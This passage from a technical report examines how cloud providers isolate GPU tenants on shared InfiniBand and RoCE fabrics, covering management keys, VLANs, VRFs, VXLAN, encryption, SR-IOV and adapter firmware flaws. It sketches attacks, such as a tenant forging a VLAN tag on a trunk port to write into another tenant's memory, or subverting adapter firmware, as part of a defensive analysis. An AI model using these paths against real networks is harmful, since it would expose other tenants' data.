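The subnet manager's host also runs the subnet administrator (SA), the part of the software that answers requests from tenants' machines. A program on A1 may need to request a route to A2, for example, or join a multicast group, which delivers one packet to several machines. These requests aren't subnet management packets, and they arrive at queue pair 1, so a firewall that blocks queue pair 0 doesn't stop them.

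The SA trusts a request that carries the correct SA_Key. It treats a request with a key of zero as untrusted, and it drops and reports a request with any other value. Ordinary tenant machines send zero, so isolation depends heavily on what the SA allows untrusted requests to do.

UFM's stricter mode, the enhanced trust model, limits untrusted senders to a short list of requests. B can still look up a path between two ports if it names both, but can't request all paths at once. It can also join or leave multicast groups, advertise a service and subscribe to some events. The operator can also stop B from making changes on behalf of another port. The mode is off by default, and the runbook tells multi-tenant operators to turn it on.

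The SA has to store each registration, so the mode can also cap how many a port may make. The runbook sets the caps at 128 multicast groups, 32 services and 32 event subscriptions per port. B has 32 ports, so it could still register for up to 4,096 groups and advertise up to 1,024 services. A cap of zero means no limit, so an operator should avoid it.

OpenSM doesn't log every forbidden request. If the same sender repeats one many times in a row, OpenSM logs it at intervals that grow to 10, 20, 50, 100 and beyond, so a flood of requests could look much smaller in the log than it was.

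Even if tenants can make only permitted requests, they could still send too many of them. Nvidia's *MAD Limiter* describes a tool that counts the management packets arriving from each LID and drops the excess before it overloads the subnet manager. Nvidia's *Changes and New Features* lists the tool as new in UFM 6.21.0. The runbook recommends version 6.19.0 or later, so a provider could follow it and still not have the tool.

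Schmitt and colleagues saw no major packet loss or other harm when they flooded their small network with test packets between ordinary computers, though they suspected that hundreds of senders could cause trouble. Their test gives little indication of how many SA queries a manager can handle. That limit matters because an overloaded manager may also fail to respond before a port's lease runs out.

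### Keys for other management traffic

The M_Key covers only subnet management packets. Nvidia's implementation has separate keys for other kinds of management traffic:

| Key | What it guards | What an unprotected fabric risks |
|---|---|---|
| VS_Key | Commands from Nvidia's diagnostic tools | A tenant using those tools on equipment it doesn't rent |
| PM_Key | Traffic and error counters | A tenant reading how busy another tenant's ports are, or resetting the counters |
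| CC_Key | Congestion control settings | A tenant slowing down other tenants' traffic |
| N2N_Key | Messages that devices exchange about routing and faults without going through the manager | False reports that disturb routing |
| AM_Key | Settings for SHARP, which lets switches do some of the summing for GPUs | Interference with the sums a training job relies on |

The CC_Key deserves attention because Schmitt and colleagues singled out the standard congestion control tool as particularly easy to abuse. The PM_Key is easier to forget. Nvidia's runbook turns on the VS, CC and N2N keys, but neither it nor the practical guidelines mention the PM_Key. Nvidia's 2026 hardened security profile includes it.

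### Oracle's GB200 clusters

Nikhil Shetty's *Securing OCI InfiniBand SuperClusters*, an undated post in Oracle's *Behind the Scenes with OCI Engineering* series, is the fullest published account of these controls in use. It covers the clusters that Oracle rents out with Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, its first to use InfiniBand. Oracle found little public guidance that was detailed enough, so it joined the trade association that owns the InfiniBand standard to get the specifications, and asked its hardware vendor about undocumented behaviour.

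Staff record the GUID of every switch and adapter during factory testing, before the rack reaches the data centre. Oracle's control software combines those records with the planned cabling to generate the static topology file, and sends the subnet manager an updated version when the hardware changes. Tenants have no chance to tamper with the GUIDs before Oracle records them, as they could if the file were made by scanning a live fabric.

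Once the fabric is running, the subnet manager gives every switch and adapter its own M_Key, which Oracle calls a MAD key, and replaces these keys daily. Oracle's manager runs at the highest priority and requires a matching SM_Key before it hands over control. To protect the fabric if the manager is temporarily absent, Oracle also turns on the firmware firewall and locks it before a tenant gets the machine.

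The limited default partition still lets tenants' machines query the subnet manager, so Oracle requires an SA_Key for sensitive queries, such as requests for GUIDs, and changes the key periodically. Nvidia's automatic rotation covers only per-port keys, so Oracle presumably changes the SA_Key some other way. Oracle also limits management traffic both per machine and in total. A total limit alone would protect the manager but could let one tenant use up another's share.

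Oracle's security team gets an alert when a device receives a wrong management key or the SA receives a wrong SA_Key, as well as when partition keys don't match. The control software also regularly checks its records of partition membership against the subnet manager's.

This description comes from Oracle, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of these defences. Experiments by Warren and by Schmitt and colleagues confirm that GUID spoofing and manager takeovers are real threats. But the experiments used small, older networks and didn't include attempts to bypass per-device keys or a static topology file, so they can't show how well Oracle's defences would work.

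Oracle also doesn't give the key's protection level or lease period, which a customer would need to judge the design. It says that devices reject changes without the right key, but that is true at every protection level. The firewall should make both settings less important, because a tenant who can't send subnet management packets can't read a key or exploit an expired lease. If the firewall failed, though, the protection level would determine whether B could read the key from A2's adapter.

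## Tenant separation on Ethernet fabrics running RoCE

An Ethernet fabric has no subnet manager for tenant B to attack, but it also lacks working partitions to separate B from tenant A. RoCE puts InfiniBand's transport header inside an Ethernet packet, and switches forward that packet like any other. Providers therefore separate RoCE tenants with the tools they use for ordinary traffic, mainly VLANs, separate routing tables and overlay networks.

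### How a RoCE packet is built

When A1 writes part of its gradient to A2, its adapter builds a packet from these parts, in this order:

| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Hardware addresses of the sender and the next device |
| IP header | 20 (IPv4) | IP addresses of the two adapters |
| UDP header | 8 | Destination port 4791, and a source port that varies by flow |
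| Base transport header | 12 | Operation, P_Key, destination queue pair, sequence number |
| RDMA extended header | 16 | Memory address, rkey, length |
| Data | Up to 4,096 | Part of the gradient |
| Checksum | 4 | Error detection |

An Ethernet checksum follows. When a write needs several packets, only the first has the extended header.

Switches normally use only the first three headers. According to Nvidia's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, port 4791 marks the packet as RoCE, and the source port can help switches spread flows over parallel links. The base transport header comes from the InfiniBand specification, according to a reply in *RoCEv2 specification*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. None of the first three headers has to identify a tenant. The checksum doesn't show which tenant sent the packet either, because it uses no secret and B can calculate a valid one for a forged packet.

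This format is RoCEv2. The older RoCEv1 has no IP or UDP header and works only within one Ethernet broadcast domain. Nvidia's driver supports both versions by default, so if an operator put A and B in the same VLAN and filtered their traffic by IP address, the filter could miss RoCEv1 packets.

### The partition key in RoCE

RoCE packets still contain a P_Key, and the receiving adapter checks it. The check can't separate tenants, though, because they normally all have the same key.

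RoCE has no subnet manager to write each port's key table. In *Infiniband Partitioning in RoCEv2*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a user quotes the specification and notes that it defines no other way to set the table. The only key the specification requires adapters to support is the default one.

Linux developers have simplified their drivers accordingly. In *RDMA/rxe*, Heib (2020) cut the partition key table in Linux's software version of RoCE from 64 entries to one fixed entry. A year later, in *RDMA/bnxt_re*, Heib did the same for Broadcom's adapters, whose driver had kept a table of up to 65,535 keys but used only the first. The remaining key, 0xFFFF, gives full membership of the default partition, which is normal on RoCE but a dangerous mistake on a shared InfiniBand fabric.

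### VLANs, routing tables and overlays

VLANs divide one Ethernet network into several. The VLAN tag adds four bytes to the Ethernet header, and 12 of its bits hold the VLAN's number. Two of the 4,096 possible values are reserved, which leaves 4,094 VLANs. Some systems allow fewer. Oracle's *Using Access VLANs with Cisco Nexus 9336C-FX2 RoCE Network Fabric Switches*, written for its Exadata database machines, limits VLAN numbers to 2744 through 3967, which allows 1,224 VLANs.

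On an access port, the switch assigns every packet to one VLAN, and the host cannot choose another. On a trunk port, the host or its adapter writes the VLAN tag, and the switch accepts any VLAN on the port's allowed list.

VLANs alone do not isolate tenants that use RoCEv2, because switches can route its packets. If a switch routes between VLANs, B1 can send a packet to A2's IP address, and the switch will forward it from B's VLAN into A's. The provider could block this with filters, but it is safer to give each tenant its own routing table, known as a VRF (virtual routing and forwarding instance). B's table then has no route to A's machines, and A and B can use the same IP addresses without conflict.

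Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* shows how to separate tenants that rent whole servers. The operator creates a VRF for the tenant on each leaf switch (a switch that servers plug into) and assigns the tenant's ports to it. Since tenant A's four servers each connect to the same eight leaf switches, A needs a VRF on all eight, with four ports in each.

The packet contains no VRF identifier. The leaf determines the VRF from the port, so B can't forge it, but this information is lost when the packet leaves for another switch. If A rented a fifth server in a different group, its packets would cross the spine switches that connect the leaves, and the leaf at the far end would need to know which VRF they belonged to.

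VXLAN identifies the tenant each packet belongs to as it crosses the fabric. The sending leaf wraps the packet in a second set of Ethernet, IP and UDP headers, plus an 8-byte VXLAN header containing a 24-bit network number, the VNI. The receiving leaf reads the VNI, removes the wrapping and looks up the destination in the matching VRF. The spines use only the outer addresses, so they need no tenant information. The wrapping adds 50 bytes, or about 1.2% for a full packet.

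The leaf switches use EVPN to determine where to send these packets. Each switch uses the routing protocol BGP to announce the addresses it can reach in each tenant's network. Juniper's design uses Type 5 announcements, which cover ranges of IP addresses instead of individual hardware addresses.

| | VLAN | VRF | VXLAN with EVPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 12 bits, 4,094 usable | None in the packet | 24 bits, about 16.8 million values |
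| Where it is added | Leaf on an access port; host or adapter on a trunk | Leaf, from the port or VLAN | Usually the leaf; otherwise a DPU or host |
| Who could forge it | Any host on a trunk that allows that VLAN | Nobody directly, but a forged VLAN tag can select the wrong VRF | A host that can reach the leaves' tunnel addresses |
| What limits its scale | VLAN numbers, and broadcasts that reach the whole VLAN | Table space on each switch | Table space for VRFs and routes, long before VNIs run out |

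If B can reach a leaf's tunnel address, it could wrap a packet itself with A's VNI and send it to that leaf for unwrapping. The provider should therefore keep tunnel addresses out of tenants' routing tables. It should also refuse BGP announcements from tenants' ports, because otherwise B could advertise A's addresses as its own.

Shared services need a deliberate exception to this separation. *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from Netris, which sells network automation to GPU clouds, describes connecting tenants to shared storage by "route leaking", which copies routes between VRFs if they match a list of permitted address ranges. This serves the same purpose as limited membership on InfiniBand but protects less against mistakes, because an overly broad list could give B a route to A. Netris intends the method mainly for the front-end network, which is a good reason to keep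 shared storage there.

Isolation can also fail when a machine changes tenants. Netris warns that updates often take effect at different speeds on different fabrics, leaving isolation briefly incomplete. The same could happen among the switches of a single fabric. When A gives up A1 and B rents it, eight ports on eight switches have to move from A's VRF to B's. If one update fails, B has root on a machine with one adapter still inside A's network. The provider can avoid this by closing all eight ports first and reopening them only after reading back the new settings.

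### Tagging at the leaf or in the adapter

When tenants rent whole servers, the leaf switch is the better place to decide which network a packet belongs to, because each server-facing port carries only one tenant's traffic.

That fails if tenants share a server. Juniper describes a server whose GPUs belong to different tenants, with a separate network card and VRF for each. If one tenant's job uses the wrong card, its traffic leaves through another tenant's VRF. For test setups, Juniper restricts which cards a job uses with environment variables such as `NCCL_IB_HCA`. These variables prevent accidents, but they wouldn't stop a tenant who can change them from using another tenant's card.

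If several virtual machines share one adapter, the leaf port can't tell their packets apart, so the server has to tag them. Oracle's *Using Exadata Secure RDMA Fabric Isolation* describes a system in which the adapter acts as a switch beneath the virtual machines and enforces their VLAN tags, while the leaf ports become trunks. Each packet has two tags, one for the partition and one for full or limited membership. This in effect recreates InfiniBand's partitions on Ethernet, with the database servers as limited members of a shared storage partition.

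Oracle says that no exploit inside a virtual machine can bypass this, because enforcement happens on the host. That argument holds only if the provider controls the host. If B rented the same server as bare metal, B could choose the tag, and the trunk would accept it. To tag packets on a bare-metal server, the provider needs hardware that the tenant doesn't control, such as a DPU. Where trunks are unavoidable, the provider can at least limit each one to the VLANs of tenants currently on the attached server.

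### A packet from B1 to A2

Suppose A uses VLAN 101 and B uses VLAN 102, each with its own VRF. A2's first adapter is on port 5 of a leaf switch and has the address 10.1.0.2. B1's first adapter is on port 9 of the same switch. B1 sends a remote write to 10.1.0.2.

On a correctly configured leaf, port 9 is an access port in B's VLAN:

1. The switch assigns the packet to B's VRF because it arrived on port 9.
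2. It looks up 10.1.0.2 in B's routing table.
3. It finds no route and drops the packet.

B1 can't change the outcome by changing the packet. If it adds a tag for VLAN 101, the access port should reject the packet. If it forges A1's source address, the switch still uses B's table. If B has given 10.1.0.2 to one of its own machines, the packet goes to that machine.

Now suppose port 9 is a trunk that allows both VLANs, perhaps because the server used to host several tenants' virtual machines. B1 tags its packet with 101:

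1. The switch reads the tag and assigns the packet to A's VRF.
2. It finds 10.1.0.2 in A's routing table and sends the packet out of port 5.
3. A2's adapter checks the P_Key, which matches because both sides use 0xFFFF.

Only the queue pair number, the sequence number and the memory key now protect A2's memory. Heer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can hijack RDMA connections despite such checks.

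If A2 were on a different leaf, the first switch would wrap the forged packet with A's VNI, and the second would accept it. As with forged partition keys on InfiniBand, the provider has to block the packet where it enters the fabric.

### Admission to Oracle's RoCE clusters

Oracle's first GPU clusters used RoCE, partly because Ethernet has far more established security tools than InfiniBand. One of them is 802.1X, a standard for authenticating devices that connect to a switch port. The device sends its credentials to the switch, which passes them to an authentication server. Until the server approves the device, the port accepts only authentication messages.

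On Oracle's RoCE clusters, a machine cannot access the back-end fabric until it has authenticated this way. The switch port's configuration then depends on which cluster Oracle's control software has assigned the machine to.

Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes* explains that the tenant must create the server inside a compute cluster and install Oracle's `oci-cn-auth` tool. The tool manages a client certificate, which the standard Linux program `wpa_supplicant` uses to authenticate each interface.

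With 802.1X, ports start out closed, so a server that nobody has rented can't send anything, and an error that leaves a port unconfigured is more likely to cut a tenant off than to connect it to someone else. 802.1X doesn't keep B off the fabric, since B is a paying customer with valid credentials. B has root on B1 and could tamper with the authentication tool, but Oracle enforces isolation in the network, so tampering should do no more than close B1's port.

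Oracle doesn't say whether the certificate determines which cluster a port joins or whether that depends on the physical port. The certificate would matter more in the first case, because B1 might enter A's cluster with one stolen from A1, which wouldn't work if the physical port decided the assignment. Oracle also doesn't say whether it separates clusters with VLANs, VRFs or an overlay, although it compares InfiniBand partitions to VLANs. It describes its RoCE design much more briefly than InfiniBand, and the RoCE account is harder for a customer to judge.

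The authentication and control systems are not on the back-end fabric, so B1 can't use it to send them forged commands or flood them with requests, as it could try to do with a subnet manager. Oracle also reserves this network for RDMA traffic, which leaves B fewer other services to attack there. The switches are still exposed because they have to process some of what tenants send, including authentication messages.

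### Encapsulation and encryption

VXLAN encapsulates packets but does not encrypt them. Anyone who obtains a copy of a packet, whether by tapping a cable or through a configuration error, can read the VNI, the rkey and the gradient data. An overlay therefore does not satisfy a requirement for encryption in transit, and neither do partition keys.

Encryption with authentication would also have helped in the trunk example. A2's adapter would reject B1's packet because B1 doesn't have A's key, provided the adapter also refused unencrypted RoCE. By 2026, vendors offered several ways to encrypt RDMA over Ethernet. Evidence that clouds use them is much thinner, and no provider seems to have said publicly that it encrypts RoCE traffic between rented GPU servers. (Google and Amazon have their own transports.)

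**MACsec** encrypts traffic on one link at a time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article promoting the chip designer Rambus, points out that each device along the path decrypts the traffic, so all of them must be trustworthy. MACsec would therefore protect A from a tapped cable but not from a misconfigured leaf, which would decrypt A's packet before sending it to the wrong port.

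Romanovsky (2023), in *mlx5 MACsec RoCEv2 support*, proposed Linux patches that extend hardware MACsec to RoCE traffic between two machines. But MACsec encrypts the IP header, so this works only if the switches between the machines don't have to route the packets. Nvidia's *MACsec Full Offload* lists full hardware offload as alpha-level and available only on ConnectX-7 and later adapters.

**IPsec** encrypts traffic between endpoints and works across routers. Because RoCE bypasses the operating system, the adapter has to do all the IPsec work. Nvidia's *IPsec Packet Offload* lists support on ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx and ConnectX-7 adapters and on BlueField-2 DPUs, with Linux 6.6 or later. It warns that bandwidth may be limited on the ConnectX-6 Dx and BlueField-2 at 100 Gbit/s and above. A tenant with root access to a bare-metal server could probably set this up without the provider's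 help.

A tenant using IPsec to protect RoCE traffic would need to check that the packets are encrypted. In *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, Sunil reported that IPsec encrypted ordinary traffic while RoCE packets still went out unencrypted. A reply mentioned a bug in the IPsec driver, fixed in Linux 6.15, but didn't establish that it was the cause. A training job would run normally without encryption, so the tenant should watch the adapter's IPsec counters, which Nvidia's guide uses to confirm that encryption is working.

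**PSP**, an open protocol from Google, also encrypts between endpoints. Nvidia lists hardware acceleration for PSP, IPsec and MACsec on its ConnectX-8 adapter, and advertises IPsec and PSP encryption at up to 800 Gbit/s on its AI network cards. Broadcom promises PSP at full line rate on its 800 Gbit/s Thor Ultra card, which was available only as samples when it was announced. These are vendor claims, not measurements of encrypted training jobs.

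In theory, **Ultra Ethernet's Transport Security Sublayer (TSS)** is the best fit for tenant isolation because it can give each job or tenant its own security domain. It is part of a new RDMA transport for AI clusters that the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, is developing. Rambus, which sells TSS designs to chipmakers, says TSS draws on IPsec and PSP. The consortium released version 1.0 of the specification in June 2025, and its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) describe the July 2026 update as mainly corrections and clarifications.

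TSS protects Ultra Ethernet's own transport, so it wouldn't encrypt A's RoCE traffic. Rambus expects the two transports to coexist for some time. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a Broadcom talk (Vaidya, 2026), lists TSS, MACsec and PSP as security options. But the Ultra Ethernet Consortium named PSP as the encryption when it called the Thor Ultra card fully compliant with its specification, and ServeTheHome (2026) also reported PSP from Broadcom's Hot Chips presentation. Buyers therefore can't assume that a compliant card has TSS ready to use.

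## SR-IOV virtual functions

When tenants' virtual machines share an adapter, the leaf switch can't separate them by port, so the adapter has to keep them apart. The usual way to do this is SR-IOV (single root I/O virtualization), which makes one adapter appear as several devices on the server's PCIe bus. The full device is the physical function (PF), which the provider's host controls. The others are virtual functions (VFs), restricted copies that the host can assign to guests.

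Suppose the provider rents slices of an inference server to tenants A and B. A's virtual machine has VF 0 and B's has VF 1, both on the same adapter. B has root inside its virtual machine but no access to the host.

### From the adapter to the guest

Nvidia's *Virtualization*, a chapter of the manual for its DOCA networking software, covers adapters with up to 127 VFs per port. Setting up A's and B's VFs takes six steps:

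1. The operator turns on SR-IOV in the server's BIOS and the adapter's firmware. The operator also turns on the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory addresses a device may reach.
2. The host tells the PF's driver how many VFs to create. Each VF gets its own PCIe address, so the operating system treats it as a separate card.
3. The host gives each VF an identity (GUIDs on InfiniBand, a MAC address on Ethernet) and sets its limits.
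4. The host's own driver claims new VFs automatically, so the host releases VF 0 and VF 1.
5. The hypervisor loads a map of A's memory into the IOMMU for VF 0 and a map of B's for VF 1, then passes each VF to its guest.
6. Each guest loads a driver, registers memory and creates queue pairs.

After that, the guests send commands straight to the adapter and the hypervisor doesn't see them. The provider's control consists of what the host sets through the PF:

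| Setting | Who controls it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of VFs | Host | Fixed while any guest holds one, a rigidity that caused trouble at Alibaba |
| GUIDs or MAC address | Host | The check against forged MAC addresses is off by default |
| Link state | Host | On InfiniBand, down after the PF's driver restarts, until the host changes it |
| VLAN tag | Guest by default | The host can take over |
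| Sending rate | Host | Per VF or per group of VFs |
| Trusted status | Host | Lets a guest receive traffic addressed to others |
| Partition key of a queue pair | Guest | Only from the keys in the VF's own table |
| Queue pairs, registered memory, memory keys | Guest | The host doesn't see them |

Every VF starts in rate group 0, which has no guaranteed bandwidth. In Nvidia's example, three other groups have guarantees, and group 0 gets nothing when every group tries to send at full speed. If the provider sold B a guarantee and left A in group 0, B could starve A of bandwidth through ordinary use.

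### Virtual ports on InfiniBand

On InfiniBand, each VF connects to the fabric through a virtual port. *InfiniBand Virtualization* (Liss, 2017) describes how the InfiniBand Trade Association designed these ports. Each has its own GID table (its addresses), partition key table, link state and counters of key violations. The virtual ports share the physical link and the rules for dividing it among classes of traffic. They normally share the adapter's LID too, though a virtual port can request its own.

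Because VF 0 and VF 1 share a LID, the LID gets a packet only as far as the adapter. To reach the right VF, the packet also needs a GID, a 128-bit address made of the fabric's 64-bit prefix and the virtual port's GUID. The adapter delivers the packet to the virtual port whose table contains that GID. If no table contains it, the packet goes to virtual port 0, which represents the physical port and belongs to the host. One of A's packets with an unmatched GID therefore goes to the provider, not to B.

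Every virtual port is visible to the subnet manager, which can put A's and B's in different partitions. It must first enable virtualization on each adapter, and until then every virtual port except port 0 stays down. *InfiniBand Virtualization Update* (Liss, 2016) explains that with an older subnet manager, the adapter falls back to working without virtualization. This failure is safe because tenants lose their connection but remain isolated.

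Sharing a cable weakens the partition checks. The switch port at the other end has to accept both tenants' keys, so it can't catch a packet from VF 1 that carries tenant A's key. The adapter can also loop packets between the two VFs back internally, so they may never reach the switch. Two VFs on one adapter therefore lack the second check that bare-metal tenants get from the switch, and tenant A depends on the adapter to check VF 1's key table correctly.

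### Queue pair 0 in the shared-port and vSwitch models

Subnet management packets, which use queue pair 0, are exempt from partition checks, so a VF that could send them would be much more dangerous than one that can only exchange data.

*Towards the InfiniBand SR-IOV vSwitch Architecture* (Tasoulas, Gran and colleagues) compares two ways of presenting VFs to the fabric. In the shared-port model, the only one InfiniBand drivers implemented at the time, the adapter looks like a single port with one LID. The PF owns queue pair 0, and the adapter discards any subnet management packet that a VF sends. Requests to the subnet administrator, which use queue pair 1, go through a proxy.

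In the vSwitch model, the adapter looks like a switch with a separate adapter behind it for each VF. Each VF has its own LID and its own set of queue pairs, apparently including a queue pair 0. A virtual machine can then keep all its addresses when it moves to another server, which was the authors' aim. The cost is in LIDs, of which a fabric has only 49,151 for individual ports. With 16 VFs per server, each server uses 17, so the fabric can hold at most

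$$\left\lfloor \frac{49{,}151}{17} \right\rfloor \times 16 = 2{,}891 \times 16 = 46{,}256 \text{ virtual machines}$$

and somewhat fewer in practice, because switches need LIDs too.

In the shared-port model, a subnet manager can't run inside a virtual machine. This benefits a provider that can't trust its guests, though Tasoulas and colleagues count it as a shortcoming. If a vSwitch gave guests a working queue pair 0, the provider would have to rely on management keys to stop them from reconfiguring the fabric.

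The association's virtual ports combine parts of both models. Each VF has independent queue pairs and can have its own LID, but only virtual port 0 may carry subnet management packets. The other virtual ports can still send general management packets, so B's guest can query the subnet administrator. The limits on untrusted queries therefore matter as much here as on bare metal.

Some adapters let the host lift the ban on VFs sending subnet management packets. Nvidia's *Single Root IO Virtualization (SR-IOV)*, from an older driver manual, describes a ConnectX-3 setting that allows this for a chosen VF, so that administrators can run diagnostics from a virtual machine. The setting is off by default. According to the manual, the ban exists because a guest that can send these packets could set management keys that the subnet manager doesn't have and lock it out of part of the network. Tenants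 should therefore never be given a VF with this setting enabled.

### Virtual GUIDs and partition tables

A VF has no GUID from the factory, so the host or the subnet manager has to assign one. On the ConnectX-3, each physical port has a table of 128 GUIDs. Entry 0 holds the port's own GUID, which the host can't change. The guest sees a single address at position 0 of its own table, and the adapter maps that position to one of the other entries in the physical port's table.

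By default, the host generates a random GUID for each VF and requests approval from the subnet manager. If the subnet manager rejects the GUID, the host retries after one second and doubles the wait after each rejection, up to one minute. The VF's link stays down until the subnet manager approves the GUID. On later adapters, the host writes the VF's GUIDs through the PF.

The subnet manager assigns partitions by GUID. B controls the guest, but the GUID is set on the host, so this arrangement removes the easiest way for B to impersonate A. It also makes the host more valuable to an intruder, who could take it over and give VF 1 any GUID. A static topology file might not reveal the change, because the physical adapter would still be on the right cable.

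Partition keys on the ConnectX-3 work in a similar way. The subnet manager fills the physical port's key table, and the host chooses which of those keys each VF sees and in what order. Nvidia's manual gives an example meant to keep two virtual machines apart:

| Position in the guest's table | Virtual machine 1 | Virtual machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0xB000 | 0xB030 |
| 1 | 0xFFFF | 0xFFFF |

The example separates ordinary IP traffic over InfiniBand because that traffic uses position 0. This separation would not hold against B, because position 1 makes both guests full members of the default partition. Making the guests limited members again fixes this. The physical table can contain both the limited and full forms of a key, so the host can expose 0x7FFF to guests and keep 0xFFFF for itself.

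With the newer virtual ports, the subnet manager can write each VF's partition table directly, as it does for physical ports. This makes the host's mapping unnecessary.

### VLAN tags and the embedded switch on RoCE

On RoCE, traffic from each VF enters the embedded switch, a packet switch inside the adapter that connects the PF, the VFs and the wire. Nvidia's adapters can handle a VF's VLAN tags in three ways:

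- With VLAN guest tagging (VGT), the default, the guest writes its own tags and the adapter passes them on unchanged.
- With VLAN switch tagging (VST), the adapter inserts a tag chosen by the host and removes it from incoming packets.
- With VGT+, the guest writes the tags, but the adapter passes only packets whose VLAN is on the host's list.

Guest tagging is unsafe on a shared adapter because the leaf port must carry both tenants' VLANs, so tenant B could forge tenant A's tag. Switch tagging prevents this because the host chooses the tag. If B wants its own VLANs, some adapters can add the provider's tag outside the guest's. The leaf then uses the outer tag to choose the tenant's network, and B can set the inner tag freely.

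The anti-spoofing check drops packets whose source MAC address differs from the one the host assigned. It is off by default, so the operator has to turn it on for each VF. It checks only the MAC address, but routers forward RoCEv2 packets between subnets by IP address, which the guest sets itself.

Steering rules can close that gap. In Linux's switchdev mode, the host installs rules in the embedded switch that match on several parts of a packet. A rule for VF 1 could accept only B's IP address as the source and wrap the packet in VXLAN with B's network number. RDMA bypasses the host's software switch but not the embedded one, so the rules also apply to remote reads and writes. However, the rules are a shared resource, so one tenant could slow another at Alibaba.

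Giving a VF trusted status can defeat some of these protections. A trusted guest can switch to promiscuous mode and receive all the multicast traffic that reaches the physical port, plus any packet whose destination matches no function on the adapter. Nvidia's manual calls letting every VF do this a severe security hole. Tenants' VFs don't need trusted status for RDMA, and the provider should leave it off.

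### What the IOMMU confines

The controls above apply only to packets, but a VF also reads and writes the server's memory. If B could make VF 1 write to an address in A's virtual machine, partitions and VLANs would not prevent the write.

Every request that VF 1 sends over PCIe carries VF 1's PCIe address. The IOMMU uses that address to find the map that the hypervisor loaded for B. It then translates the guest memory address in the request into a physical address, or blocks the request if the map has no entry for it. The adapter can therefore reach only B's memory through VF 1, whatever addresses B registers. The hypervisor normally has to pin a guest's memory before it passes the VF through, which slowed container startup at Alibaba.

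GPUDirect RDMA complicates this because the adapter exchanges data with a GPU instead of main memory. The adapter and GPU usually sit under the same PCIe switch, and the shortest path between them runs through that switch. The IOMMU is further up, next to the processor, so traffic that takes the shortest path bypasses it.

Access control services (ACS) are PCIe features that can force peer-to-peer traffic up to the IOMMU and back down. This restores the IOMMU's check, but it lengthens the path and can greatly reduce bandwidth, so operators of bare-metal GPU servers often turn the redirection off. Turning it off is harder with virtual machines, because Linux groups devices it can't isolate from one another and won't split a group between guests.

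With address translation services (ATS), the adapter requests translations from the IOMMU in advance, caches them, and marks later requests as already translated. With a suitable ACS setting, the PCIe switch sends those requests straight to the GPU. This preserves most of GPUDirect RDMA's speed and lets each guest keep its own memory map. But the IOMMU doesn't translate marked addresses again, so the scheme relies on the adapter to use only translations it received from the IOMMU.

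How much this matters depends on whether tenants share the server. If A and B share it, direct traffic that skips the IOMMU could let B's VF reach A's GPU, so the provider should keep the redirection on or use ATS with adapters it trusts. If A rents the whole server, every GPU and VF is A's, and direct traffic between them reaches only A's own data. Azure uses VFs on its large training machines, but each server has only one tenant. The provider's own equipment, such as the hypervisor's memory or a DPU on the same PCIe bus, is still at risk there.

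### How far a VF isolates

A VF supplies some of the seven properties that would make A safe from B, and only if the host has set it up properly:

| Property | What the VF contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No packets between tenants | Its own partition table or a VLAN tag from the host | Adapter firmware that enforces them |
| No false identity | GUIDs or a MAC address from the host | On RoCE, the anti-spoofing check and a rule for IP addresses |
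| No changes to the fabric | No subnet management packets | Firmware that discards them, and a host that hasn't lifted the ban |
| No view of A's machines | Very little | Limits on queries to the subnet administrator |
| No slowing A down | A cap on sending rate | Protection for the adapter's caches and processing units, which VFs share |
| No inference about A's activity | Nothing | Measures against timing attacks |
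| Nothing left for the next tenant | No ordinary way for the guest to replace firmware | Clean GPUs and memory, and firmware that the guest can't corrupt |

Firmware is the weak point, since the first three properties all depend on it. On 1 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed two flaws that a guest could reach. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database, describes a fault in the command interface of ConnectX and BlueField devices. A user with access to a VF could send crafted input that makes the device write outside the intended memory, and might then run code on the device. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes the second flaw in the same way. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The second flaw's score assumes that the attacker has low privileges and needs no help from another user, and that the effect extends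 beyond the flawed component.

That is close to the worst case for a shared adapter, because B could subvert the code that checks partition keys, inserts VLAN tags and discards subnet management packets. The leaf switch would still limit B to the keys and VLANs allowed on the adapter's cable, which include A's.

A provider shouldn't treat the IOMMU as an independent barrier between two guests that share a compromised adapter. The adapter attaches a PCIe address to each memory request, so corrupted firmware might send a request under VF 0's address and reach A's memory. With ATS on, it might also mark a false memory address as already translated. The records don't describe such an attack, and it could be difficult in practice.

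Other flaws were in the software around the VF. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23263* (2025) describes a flaw in VGT+, the feature that restricts a guest to a list of VLANs. An attacker in a virtual machine might use it to gain privileges or disrupt the VLAN. Providers that used VGT+ to separate tenants were therefore relying on a flawed feature. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the repaired releases of Nvidia's host software. In September 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23259* (2025) recorded a less serious flaw, scored 6.5, in a driver that lets programs handle packets without the kernel. An attacker in a virtual machine might use it to obtain information or disrupt the network interface.

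Replacing VFs with another virtual device doesn't remove the problem. BlueField DPUs can also present guests with a virtio network card, a standard virtual device. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports a flaw in that component, also scored 9.0, that could let a guest write chosen data to a chosen memory address and run code. Nvidia found the flaw internally and knew of no attacks when it disclosed it in July 2026.

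Some adapter flaws require access that a guest with a VF shouldn't have. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes one that also involves running code on ConnectX and BlueField devices, but the attacker needs high privileges and access to the management interface. A bare-metal tenant might have both.

Fixing the VF flaws requires new firmware. Nvidia's live migration for VFs works only on Ethernet and needs the same firmware version at both ends, so a provider can't use it to move guests to an updated server and has to interrupt them at some point. Fixes can also arrive late through server makers. Nvidia published its bulletin on the management-interface flaw in October 2025, and Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) first appeared more than four months later, on 3 March 2026. Dell lists firmware 40.46.3048 for the ConnectX-8, which is newer than 46.3008, the first main-branch release without the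 second VF flaw, so a server with Dell's update should have both fixes.

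## Bare-metal tenants with root access to the adapter

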